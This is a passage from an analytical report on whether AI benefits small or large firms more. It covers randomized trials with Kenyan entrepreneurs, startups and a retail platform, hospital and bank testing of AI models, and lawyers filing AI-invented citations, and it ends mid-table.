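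One American result does favor large firms directly. In firms with several plants, plants that did not use AI had about 40 percent higher labor productivity when a sister plant did, again according to instrumental-variable estimates. A firm might test AI in one factory and apply what it learns in five others, which a single-plant firm cannot do. But a firm might also move orders away from the plant that AI has disrupted. The other plants would then look more productive because they were busier, even if the firm as a whole gained nothing. The 40 percent estimate is also large enough to warrant the same caution as the 44 percent loss.

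Much of this may not apply to chatbot subscriptions. Industrial AI of that period often had to be trained on a factory's own data, as with a camera system that learns to spot defects. That training is a large fixed cost, so large manufacturers should have an advantage with these systems that they don't have when using a chatbot to draft emails.

### Comparing size with what comes with it

The studies differ in which firms they compare and in which complementary assets they record.

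| Study | Main comparison of gains | Complementary assets measured | Covers generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues, EU | By firm size | Spending on software, data and training | Not separately from older analytics |
| Statistics Canada, Canada | Adopters and non-adopters, size held constant | Analytics, robotics, cloud, research and training | No |
| Siedschlag and Duran, Ireland | By what the AI is for | Workflow and decision tools | Last two years only |
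| Calvino and Fontanelli, France | Buyers and developers | Digital skills, infrastructure and other technology | Hardly |
| *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, US factories | By age, size held constant | Management practices and computing infrastructure | No |

The European study measures how gains from AI differ by firm size, while the Canadian and French studies have better measures of the other assets large firms may have. A convincing test would combine both kinds of measurement in the same sample. Suppose large firms gain 5 percent from AI and small ones 1 percent. If the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1 among firms with equally good data, software and training, those assets account for three-quarters of it. If the gap stays at 4, something else about large firms is responsible, such as cheaper finance or more work that suits AI. In the French study, the size gap in buying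 AI shrinks in a comparison of this kind, which gives some reason to expect that the gap in gains would too.

Even that test would leave out staff who check AI output, because none of these studies counts them or records how much output a firm reviews. The closest measure is spending on training, but a firm can spend heavily on teaching people to use AI without making anyone responsible for catching the AI's mistakes.

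## Randomized experiments in small firms

Most of the evidence on gains so far is subject to selection bias. Randomized experiments avoid this problem by assigning AI to firms at random, so if those firms outperform the others by more than chance would explain, AI must be the cause.

Three randomized experiments have been run in small firms or on their behalf. One gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser, another taught startups that already had AI where to use it, and the third gave shoppers on a retail platform AI features that the platform had built. None was designed to compare small firms with large ones, so they can't establish which gain more, but they can show what small firms lack that keeps them from gaining and whether someone else can supply it.

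### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment that gave 322 Kenyan entrepreneurs a business adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Another 318 entrepreneurs got links to free business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. Giving both groups something made it less likely that one would report better results just because it had received something from researchers.

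These were very small businesses, such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been trading for a year. Nine in ten businesses made a profit of about $15 to $340 a month.

Over the next two months or so, the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to compare businesses that started above and below median performance. The weaker half did nearly 10 percent worse than similar businesses without the adviser, while the stronger half may have done over 15 percent better.

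The gain is much less certain than the loss. An earlier version of the paper (Otis and colleagues, 2024), which put the loss at 8 percent, gives ranges that work out to a loss of roughly 3 to 13 percent for the weaker half, and between a 2 percent loss and a 30 percent gain for the stronger half. The evidence that the adviser affected the two halves differently is therefore better than the evidence that it helped anyone.

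"Stronger" means higher revenue and profit in shillings, so the stronger businesses were also larger by sales. But all the businesses were tiny, so the comparison can't show how large firms would have fared. Business strength also wasn't randomly assigned, so the owner's skill or the shop's location could explain the difference.

### Same questions, different choices

Otis and colleagues had the text of every chat and also asked owners in both groups to describe recent changes to their businesses. The table combines results from the published paper's online appendix.

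| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent, per user | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| Suggestions received, per user | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| Owners reporting discounts or advertising, without the adviser | 41% | 55% |
| Owners reporting discounts or advertising, with the adviser | 53% | 50% |

Weaker and stronger owners asked about similar things and got similar advice. A statistical model could not distinguish the two groups by their questions any better than chance. They differed in the advice they acted on. With the AI adviser, weaker owners turned more often to discounts and advertising, which cost money whether or not they bring in customers. Stronger owners more often credited the AI with specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

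That explanation is plausible, but the table shows that stronger owners without the adviser reported discounts or advertising about as often as weaker owners with it, so these can't be bad ideas in general. Either the weaker owners used them in the wrong circumstances or something else reduced their earnings, and short survey answers can't show which. The researchers also looked for the mechanisms they had specified in advance, such as better management practices, and found no clear changes.

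Two of the chats illustrate what choosing well might involve. One weaker owner sold milk and had lost customers after passing on a supplier's price rise. The adviser suggested, among other things, giving a free litre to anyone who bought ten. If milk costs the seller 50 shillings a litre and sells for 60 (invented prices), the profit on ten litres is 100 shillings, and the free litre takes away half of it. The chat doesn't show whether the seller tried this. The seller tried yogurt, another of the adviser's ideas, and reported that it hadn't worked. The adviser then suggested making cheese, delivering milk and selling ice cream.

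One of the stronger owners ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus with several competitors. The adviser proposed unusual dishes, a loyalty program and community events. The owner replied that unusual dishes would cost more to make and push prices beyond what low-income customers would pay, and that community events needed capital. The adviser then suggested cheaper versions, such as paper punch cards and dishes made from affordable local ingredients. When the owner mentioned the risk of changing the menu, the adviser recommended trying new dishes gradually.

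The fast-food owner checked the AI's advice against knowledge of what the customers could afford, without extra staff or software. Two conversations can't show that this separated the two halves, but they do show that even a one-person business needs something besides the AI, in this case knowledge of its customers, and that owners differ in how much of it they have.

In most earlier experiments, AI helped weaker workers most. Otis and colleagues point out that those experiments used narrow tasks, such as answering customer support messages, where the AI's suggestions were mostly good or mostly bad. An owner who can ask about anything gets both good and bad suggestions and has to choose which to follow. Weaker owners might therefore still gain from AI that does one well-defined job.

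### What a newer model would change

GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the adviser had no current information and no access to the owners' accounts. A current system could ask the milk seller for the cost price, calculate how the free litre would affect profit and advise against it. Owners who choose badly would lose less if they got fewer harmful suggestions, so the 10 percent loss is a poor guide to the effect of an adviser built today.

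The design was also part of the problem. The researchers had instructed the adviser to answer each business question with three to five strategies, which left the owner to choose among them. Different instructions might have led it to recommend one strategy or doing nothing.

But even with a better model, the owner has to use judgment, both in mentioning that most customers are passing through on their way to a bus and in deciding whether to act on the advice. More persuasive advice could even make a bad suggestion harder to reject.

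Since the experiment, the control group's access to AI has probably changed more than the model has. In 2023, 36 percent of the entrepreneurs already used ChatGPT at least once a week, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an adviser where some AI was already in use. If the experiment were repeated now, more of the control group would have a capable assistant of their own, and the difference between the groups might shrink even if AI had become much more useful.

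### Showing startups where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 startups in a business program in late 2025. All the startups got access to leading AI models, credits to use them and technical classes. Half also attended workshops on how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

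The experiment tested whether firms with AI know where to use it, rather than comparing firms with AI to firms without it. Kim, Kim and Koning call finding where to use AI the mapping problem, which is close to what Bresnahan and Greenstein called co-invention.

*AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a commentary on the trial, describes some of the cases the founders studied. In one, a company had automated all eight steps of collecting payment from customers instead of speeding up just one. In another, a single product manager could release new features continuously without a team of engineers. The workshops took an hour a week and taught no technical skills.

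The startups that saw these cases found 44 percent more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to acquire paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5 percent less outside capital, while their demand for labor did not change.

The increase in AI uses is the best supported of these results, because the researchers named it as a main outcome when they registered the trial as *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025). But founders counted their own uses, and those who had just spent weeks discussing uses of AI may have been more likely to notice and report them.

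Revenue was a secondary outcome, and its gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. The top startups in the treated group earned far more than the top startups in the other group, while those lower down differed less. A few firms can therefore determine the difference in revenue between the groups. In a hypothetical example, each group has 250 startups, of which 80 earn $5,000 each and the rest earn nothing. If nine of the rest in the treated group instead earn $40,000 each, that group's total revenue is $760,000 against $400,000, or 1.9 times as much.

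Suppose those nine would have succeeded after either set of workshops, and chance had put four of them in the other group. The totals would be $600,000 and $560,000, and nearly all of the difference would disappear. The figure of $40,000 per firm is realistic. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* describes a startup in the trial that went from nothing to that amount in ten weeks, with four paying customers. The true effect may well be large, but the estimate of 1.9 is too uncertain to base a business plan on.

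The fall in capital is a fall in the amount founders expected to need, which is the measure Kim and colleagues had said they would use. The workshops may have changed those expectations directly. According to the commentary, one workshop case described a company that used AI to delay raising venture capital. A founder who heard about it might ask investors for less money before saving any. The Harvard summary presents the fall as proof that AI lets firms grow without a matching rise in inputs, but a measure of founders' plans is not enough to prove this.

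Dropouts are another source of doubt, since 585 startups had enrolled when the researchers registered the trial and 515 appear in the results. This would bias the comparison if the two sets of workshops drove away different kinds of founders, but the groups ended up almost equal in size, at 255 and 260. It's also too early to say how long the gains last, because the paper came out in March 2026, before the researchers could measure survival six months after the program, one of the trial's main outcomes.

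### Ordinary small firms

These startups are not typical small firms. *Beyond Demo Day* (Baek and Hegde, 2026) found that startups that enter such programs already look better than those that don't. The founders in this trial had also set aside several hours a week to learn about AI. A partner in a 12-person accounting firm would have to take those hours from billable work.

The startups in the trial also had little to reorganize. One, a field services business, turned the work of a dispatcher, a bookkeeper, a scheduler and a collections team into a sequence of AI modules. A forty-year-old firm that tried this would have to move its records, retrain or dismiss longtime employees, and keep serving its customers in the meantime. The losses at older American factories suggest how badly that can go. But being young, with little to reorganize, isn't enough to ensure that a firm gains from AI.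 The Kenyan businesses were typically only a year old, and the weaker half still did worse on average with the AI adviser than without it.

A startup can also grow much faster than most small firms. A software company that finds a better way to work may sell to ten times as many customers within a year, whereas a roofing company can take on only as much work as its roofers can do. Since the revenue gains in the trial were mostly among the highest-earning firms, an ordinary small firm might find just as many new uses for AI but see a far smaller rise in sales.

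The increase in AI uses seems more likely to carry over to ordinary small businesses, because it doesn't depend on fast growth. These founders had leading models, technical training and strong incentives to use AI, yet they still found uses they had missed when they spent an hour a week on examples from other companies. An accounting firm with a chatbot subscription and no training has presumably missed more. Whether it would gain from finding them depends on how much of its work suits AI. Testing the same workshops with ordinary local businesses would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

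### A platform that runs the AI

Many small firms sell through large online platforms, which can decide where to use AI and build it for them. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on a platform that connects hundreds of thousands of sellers, mostly small businesses, with customers in more than 100 countries. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business and tested each addition on a random share of customers or products. Detailed sales data exist for five of the seven additions.

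| Use of AI | What it was compared with | Whose products | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message saying no help was available | The platform's own | +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | The platform's and other sellers' | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, or none | The platform's own | +2.1% |
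| Marketing messages to phones | Messages written by staff | The platform's and other sellers' | +1.6% (not significant) |
| Titles for Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | The platform's and other sellers' | −4.5% (not significant) |

The 16.3 percent gain comes from the platform's own products, so it doesn't measure what small sellers gained from the platform's AI. The customers in the control group also had nobody to ask. In a separate comparison, the chatbot performed about as well as human agents. A shop that already answers questions promptly should therefore gain little in sales from replacing its staff with a chatbot, though it may save on wages.

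This supports the view that AI is worth most to a firm that would otherwise leave a job undone. Fang and colleagues note that many small sellers can't offer live help in several languages. The smallest quarter of sellers also left disputed card payments uncontested 1.7 times as often as the largest quarter. When the platform used AI to contest such disputes, the success rate rose by 15 percent, according to its own analysts.

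### Did small sellers gain more?

The October 2025 version of the paper stated in its abstract that smaller and newer sellers gained disproportionately. The June 2026 version still reports the results by seller size but describes them as imprecise, and they are clearest for the search experiment.

| How sellers are divided | Smaller or newer sellers | Larger or older sellers | Chance of so large a gap if there were no real difference |
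|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | +3.7% | +2.2% | 57% |
| Under five years on the platform, or longer | +5.4% | +0.6% | 7% |
| Fewer than three staff accounts, or more | +5.2% | +0.2% | 5% |

The gap by annual sales, the most direct measure of size, could easily be due to chance. The other two rows are more persuasive, but one of them measures age rather than size. The advertising experiment showed no difference by size, and the marketing messages showed only weak evidence of one. Together, the results tentatively suggest that small sellers gained more, and they give no sign that large ones did. This is roughly what the fixed-cost theory predicts when someone else pays the fixed cost.

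Barwick and colleagues found a far larger effect among small sellers who chose to adopt AI tools on a Chinese platform, with monthly sales rising 51.6 percent. The tools and markets differ, so both results could be right. But no single use of AI in the randomized experiments had an effect close to that size, which is a reason to suspect that some of the 51.6 percent reflects which sellers adopted the tools and when.

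### Testing on a million shoppers

The platform also provided local evaluation, which a small seller would struggle to do alone. Most people who search buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so a small change in average sales is hard to detect. With purchases as variable as those in the search experiment, a test needs about 1.7 million customers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2.9 percent increase. Detecting the chatbot's much larger effect still takes about 20,000 customers in each group.

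These numbers are no lower for a smaller shop. A seller with 3,000 customers a year could adopt AI-written advertisement titles, lose 4.5 percent of its sales and never learn why. The platform at least had warning signs, because advertisements with AI-written titles got fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues think this probably happened because the model, which nobody had adapted to advertising, left out words that buyers search for.

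Integration is similar, because one technical team built all seven uses, connected them to product and sales records the platform already held, and could spread the cost over every seller. By 2025 the platform was running more than 60 AI applications. The reported gains are in sales, not profit, because they leave out what the platform spent on building and running the AI.

Sellers who get AI this way depend on the platform to let them keep the benefit. If a seller makes 20 cents on each extra dollar of sales, a 2.9 percent increase in sales adds profit equal to about 0.6 percent of its previous revenue. The platform could take all of that profit by raising its commission by a little under 0.6 percentage points, and the sellers couldn't easily take the search tool elsewhere.

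### How much judgment outsiders can supply

The three experiments differed in how much firms had to decide. The Kenyan adviser offered ideas and left owners to pick the good ones, and the weaker owners earned less on average than they would have without it. The startup workshops gave founders worked examples of where AI had helped, which narrowed their search for uses. On the retail platform, sellers had nothing to decide, and the smaller ones seem to have done at least as well as the rest. The firms and countries differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results suggest that weaker firms do better when someone else has already worked out where to use AI and tested it there.

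A platform can do this only for work that is much the same for every seller, such as translating a search. It can't run an experiment on whether one milk seller in Nairobi should stock yogurt. For decisions like that, a person would have to supply the missing judgment. In a further test of the retail chatbot, it could pass customers on to human agents, and sales were 25 percent higher than with no help at all. For the milk seller, the equivalent might be a mentor or an accountant to call before acting on the AI's advice. Testing this would be a natural next step, because it would show whether the weaker owners lacked good ideas or only someone to talk them out of bad ones.

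Large firms often already employ such people. A branch manager in a dairy chain who wanted to give away every eleventh litre would probably need approval from head office, where someone would work out the cost. So the approvals that slow large firms down may also protect them from losses like those the weaker Kenyan businesses suffered.

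## Checking AI output: evidence from hospitals, banks and law firms

Larger American hospitals are more likely than small ones to test the AI they use, but belonging to a group of hospitals makes a much bigger difference than having many beds. In banking, supervisors expect more testing from large banks, but it is hard to find figures on how much testing banks of each size do. Nearly all the law firms that courts have caught filing citations invented by AI are small, but small firms also make up most of the profession.

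The hospital evidence is mostly about local evaluation and the court cases are about verification, and an organization can be good at one of these but bad at the other.

### Why hospitals test on their own patients

Many hospitals use predictive models that score each patient's risk of problems such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To test a model locally, a hospital can run it on past patients' records and count the missed cases and false alarms. The hospital can then compare the results for different groups of patients, and repeat the count once staff are using the model.

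A model that works well in one hospital can be useless in another, even if it is equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones in both. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of patients who develop sepsis and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who don't. The sepsis rates below are invented.

| Per 1,000 patients | City hospital | Rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Develop sepsis | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 8 |
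| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 7.5% |

Nurses at the rural hospital would soon learn to ignore the alarm, and they could not have predicted this from the results the developer published from the city hospital.

The model may also be worse at telling patients apart in a new place. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* notes that performance depends heavily on the training data and may deteriorate for particular patients. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* describes a widely used algorithm that measured how ill patients were by their past health costs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, so the algorithm picked out too few of them for extra care. A hospital could have confirmed that the algorithm predicted costs accurately and still missed the problem.

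Small hospitals have too few cases to test a model well, whatever their budget. If a rural hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and the model catches eight of its ten sepsis cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. A city hospital with 20,000 patients would have 2,000 cases and could measure the rate to within about 2 percentage points. The rural hospital could pool its records with those of similar hospitals, but the result would reflect how the model performs on their patients as well as its own.

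### Which hospitals test

ASTP/ONC, the US health department's technology office, reports the main national figures in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). They come from an American Hospital Association survey that about half of hospitals answered. The last three columns show what share of the hospitals that use predictive AI had tested or monitored most or all of their models.

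| 2024 | Use predictive AI | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100–399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

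Above 100 beds, a hospital's size makes almost no difference to whether it tests AI for accuracy or bias. Hospitals that belong to a system are more likely to test than those that don't, by 35 percentage points for accuracy and 31 for bias. A 40-bed hospital in a large system can presumably use the system's analysts and AI committee. The fixed-cost theory predicts this pattern if the system, rather than the individual hospital, pays for testing.

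However, the survey asked whether hospitals had evaluated models on data from "your hospital or health system". A small member hospital could truthfully say yes even if its health system had tested a model only on patients in a city 200 miles away. The table may therefore overstate how much member hospitals know about a model's performance on their own patients.

Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82 percent said they had tested at least a few models for accuracy and 15 percent said they did not know, which leaves about 3 percent that had tested none. The "don't know" answers are worrying because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, although a clinical department may have run tests without that person's knowledge.

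About 65 percent of system hospitals use predictive AI and have tested most of it for accuracy (86 percent times 76 percent, from the first two columns), compared with 15 percent of independent hospitals. But the share that use predictive AI without having confirmed that they tested most of it is about the same in both groups, at 21 percent of system hospitals and 22 percent of independent ones. Independent hospitals that use predictive AI are less likely to have tested most of it, but fewer independent hospitals use it at all.

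The gap in testing widened between 2023 and 2024. Among hospitals that used AI, the share that had tested most of their models for accuracy rose from 66 to 76 percent for those in a hospital system, and slipped from 44 to 41 percent for independent ones. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so their small decline could be due to chance.

Money also seems to affect whether hospitals check their models. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65 percent of hospitals in the 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44 percent for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a system or had developed their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals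 are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use models at all.

A hospital with high margins can afford to hire analysts to test its models, but good management might also explain both the margins and the testing. The link between developing models and testing them is easier to explain, since a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one. These employees are a complementary asset to the model, and a hospital that buys a model instead saves the cost of employing them but then lacks them when it needs to check what it bought.

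Vendors may be able to fill some of this gap. Among hospitals using AI, 80 percent of those with electronic records from Epic, the market leader, had tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52 percent of those with other vendors. Epic's software may make testing easier, or the hospitals that buy it may have more money and staff. If the software is the reason, a small hospital could rent much of what it needs for local evaluation. Of the small hospitals using predictive AI, 85 percent already get some of that AI from the vendor of their records system.

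None of these surveys shows that testing made the AI more useful. A hospital that tested a model, found it poor and kept it anyway would give the same answer as one that replaced it.

### The most thorough hospitals adopted generative AI later

Testing takes time, so hospitals that do a lot of it may fall behind in adopting AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) compared each hospital's use of generative AI in 2024 with how many of the three practices (testing for accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring in use) it applied to most or all of its predictive models.

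| Practices applied to most predictive models | Share of hospitals with such models | Already using generative AI | Planning to within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% |

Hospitals with all three practices were less likely to be using generative AI than those with one or two, but most of those not yet using it planned to start within a year. Among hospitals that used it or planned to within a year, Everson and colleagues found that those with all three practices were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those with one, after adjusting for hospital characteristics. The researchers suggest that the hospitals with all three had the technical ability but wanted better evidence first.

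The comparison covers a single year, so it can't show that testing caused the delay. If testing did cause it, hospitals that check a tool lose months of use as well as paying analysts' salaries. This would mainly affect the better-equipped hospitals, which do most of the testing, and would shrink their lead over the others.

Some hospitals adopted generative AI with little experience of testing predictive AI. According to the table, about 23 percent of the hospitals that used both had applied none of the three practices to most of their predictive models. Large hospitals were more likely than small ones to use generative AI (42 percent versus 27 percent), but size had no clear effect after the researchers adjusted for software vendor, experience with predictive AI and other characteristics.

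Adoption then accelerated. In 2025, 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The previous year's figure of 32 percent covered only AI connected to the hospital's electronic records, so the fairest comparison is with 61 percent in 2025. Critical access hospitals, the smallest remote hospitals, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI after adjusting for other differences, but about equally likely to use generative AI.

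The most common use, at 73 percent of hospitals, was writing clinical notes from recordings of patients' visits. Tests designed for predictive models are hard to apply to this work. A sepsis prediction can be checked within days against what happened to the patient, but only someone who was in the room can say whether a note leaves out a symptom the patient mentioned. If the doctor has to read every note, a large hospital system loses the advantage it would get from checking only a sample.

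### Banks: more is expected of the large ones

Banks have long used models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and American supervisors have published guidance on the risks of such models since at least 1997. The latest version is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the main federal bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026. It describes good checking as the work of people with enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change, who examine how a model works, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change.

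A small bank would struggle to find such people. If one employee chose the credit model, runs it and reports to the only executive who understands it, nobody is left to challenge it independently. The regulators partly accept this. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize any bank just for not following it.

In *Model Risk Management* (2025), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks with up to $30 billion in assets that they do not have to validate their models every year. Some small, simple banks had been carrying out full annual validations, or had set up their own modeling teams in case a supplier's model became unavailable, without considering whether their risks justified it.

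Small organizations can check thoroughly if they believe a regulator demands it, though the cost may exceed the benefit. A gap in testing between large and small banks could therefore partly reflect what regulators ask for. If hospitals face less of this pressure, they provide a better test of whether size itself leads to more checking.

The Federal Reserve's guidance says that banks should understand the models they buy and compare the output with real outcomes, even though the vendor may not share its code, data or methods. Banks can use outside validators, and ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* says that this can be defensible if the validators have the expertise and authority to challenge the model's owners. ProSight, a financial industry association, has its own Model Validation Consortium. Sharing validators makes sense when many small banks use the same vendor's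 model, because much of the work of understanding its design is the same for each bank. Each would still need to compare the predictions with its own borrowers' behavior.

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC has acknowledged that the industry is still working out how to validate advanced AI. A large bank therefore can't simply apply its existing procedures to a chatbot, but it has validation staff who can develop new ones.

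*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that bank examiners had made questions about AI part of routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of American banks, had published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The Treasury has issued the first two of six planned guides on managing AI risk (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). This free material saves a small bank some of the work of deciding what to check, but its staff still have to do the checking.

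Surveys of banks offer only indirect evidence on size. In American Banker's *Exclusive research*, 48 percent of respondents from national banks said their employer had a formal internal AI training program, compared with 35 percent at midsized banks, 28 percent at community banks and 20 percent at credit unions. This fits the idea that larger banks are better prepared to check AI, but training is only a rough measure of checking. In *Survey Results*, a survey of community banks by the consultancy Wolf & Company, 30 percent used AI only ad hoc or as part of a vendor's product. These banks may not have identified which of their software contains AI, let alone tested it.

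Banks can also reduce the need for checking by limiting what they use AI for. The ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026) found that banks favor low-risk uses that support human judgment, such as reviewing documents, over talking to customers or making decisions. This makes sense for a bank with few people to check AI output, but the bank gives up any gains from riskier uses. If small banks limit themselves more than large ones do, they could have fewer AI failures and still gain less from AI.

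### Law: who files invented citations

AI sometimes invents court decisions when lawyers ask it to find support for an argument, and some lawyers have filed the results without looking the cases up. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 American cases up to October 2025 in which a court or the opposing side suspected or showed that AI had caused errors in a lawyer's filing. Some cases involved more than one firm.

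| Size of practice | Practices involved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

Lawyers in practices of up to 25 people thus account for 90 percent of the total. This doesn't by itself show that small practices are more likely than large ones to file invented citations, because the study doesn't give small practices' share of all court filings. If that share is also 90 percent, the two groups file invented citations at the same rate. If it is 70 percent, small practices' rate per filing is nearly four times as high.

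The errors that get caught are not a random sample either. A large firm may face better-funded opponents who look up every citation, which would make its errors more likely to be caught than a small firm's. Or its opponents may prefer to settle quietly, so the errors never reach a judge. Small practices may also use AI for legal research more often, so a higher rate of caught errors per filing would not necessarily mean that they check less carefully.

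Pfefferkorn thinks that overwork and a lack of support make it hard for lawyers in small practices to check everything, which is plausible but would be difficult to test with court records. Using consumer chatbots instead of professional tools cannot be the only reason small practices get into trouble, because lawyers also need to read the cases that professional tools cite. The tool is known in only 34 of the 114 cases. Half of those involved ChatGPT, but six involved AI tools from the legal publisher Westlaw and three involved tools from its competitor Lexis.

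Another 160 American cases in the same database involved people representing themselves, who have even less help with checking than a lawyer working alone. It is hard to infer their error rate from this count without knowing how many such people use AI.

Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) found that the number of cases rose sevenfold in 2025, and the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted more than 220 in federal courts in the first three months of 2026. The increase could come from more people using AI, more errors per user or judges being more alert, so it is not evidence that lawyers have become more careless.

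### The price of checking late

The hospital surveys record who tests AI but not how many hours the testing takes. Court orders do show how much it can cost to leave the checking to someone else. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, a court in Illinois ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay a combined $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered their fake citations. The UIC Law Library describes a Florida case where the court awarded more than $85,000 in attorneys' fees.

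These sums are much larger than the cost of checking beforehand. If a lawyer bills $500 an hour and needs six minutes to look up a case, $59,500 would pay for looking up 1,190 cases, far more than a brief would normally cite. But the awards are a poor guide to what verification normally costs, because each covers the whole dispute over a faulty filing, including the legal argument about what to do with it, and the biggest awards are the ones that reach the news.

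Looking up citations also has almost no fixed cost, because each brief needs its own check. A large firm can give the job to a junior lawyer or a librarian, while a lawyer working alone has to give up billable hours. On this evidence, division of labor may explain more of any size gap in checking legal work than fixed costs do.

### Can AI make checking cheap?

If AI could check AI output reliably, the size of an organization's review staff would matter much less. Invented citations are a good candidate for automated checking because software can look up each case in a database. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson count more than 1,000 filings with invented citations and consider whether courts could screen for them automatically. A lawyer working alone could quickly run the same kind of check before filing.

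However, a citation can be real and still not support the argument. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of polished filings in which every case exists but no lawyer seems to have thought about the law or the facts. A tool that only checks whether the cases exist would not flag these filings. It might even make them more common if lawyers took a clean result to mean that the whole brief was sound.

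Software offers a strong example of automated checking. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. A computer can check every step of such a proof. One proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Few organizations could previously do this kind of work. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct, for example, took 20 person-years.

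This could benefit small firms more than large ones. Anyone who uses one of these libraries benefits from the proof, including a company with three programmers that could never have paid for it. Where a computer can check the result exactly, firms may be able to rent verification or even get it for free.

But someone first has to state exactly what the software must do, which is possible for few kinds of work. A proof that a payroll program never crashes does not show that it applies the right tax rate. It is even harder to specify, in a form a computer can check, what makes a clinical note complete or a letter good advice for a particular client.

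A more reliable model needs less checking, but firms have to test models to learn which is more reliable for their work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on questions they can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

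A model that guesses often may still be the right choice, because it may be able to answer more questions without guessing. Suppose the accounting firm asks two models 1,000 tax questions (the numbers they can answer without guessing are invented).

| | Model that guesses 59% of the time | Model that guesses 11% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 59 | 22 |
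| Questions left unanswered | 41 | 178 |

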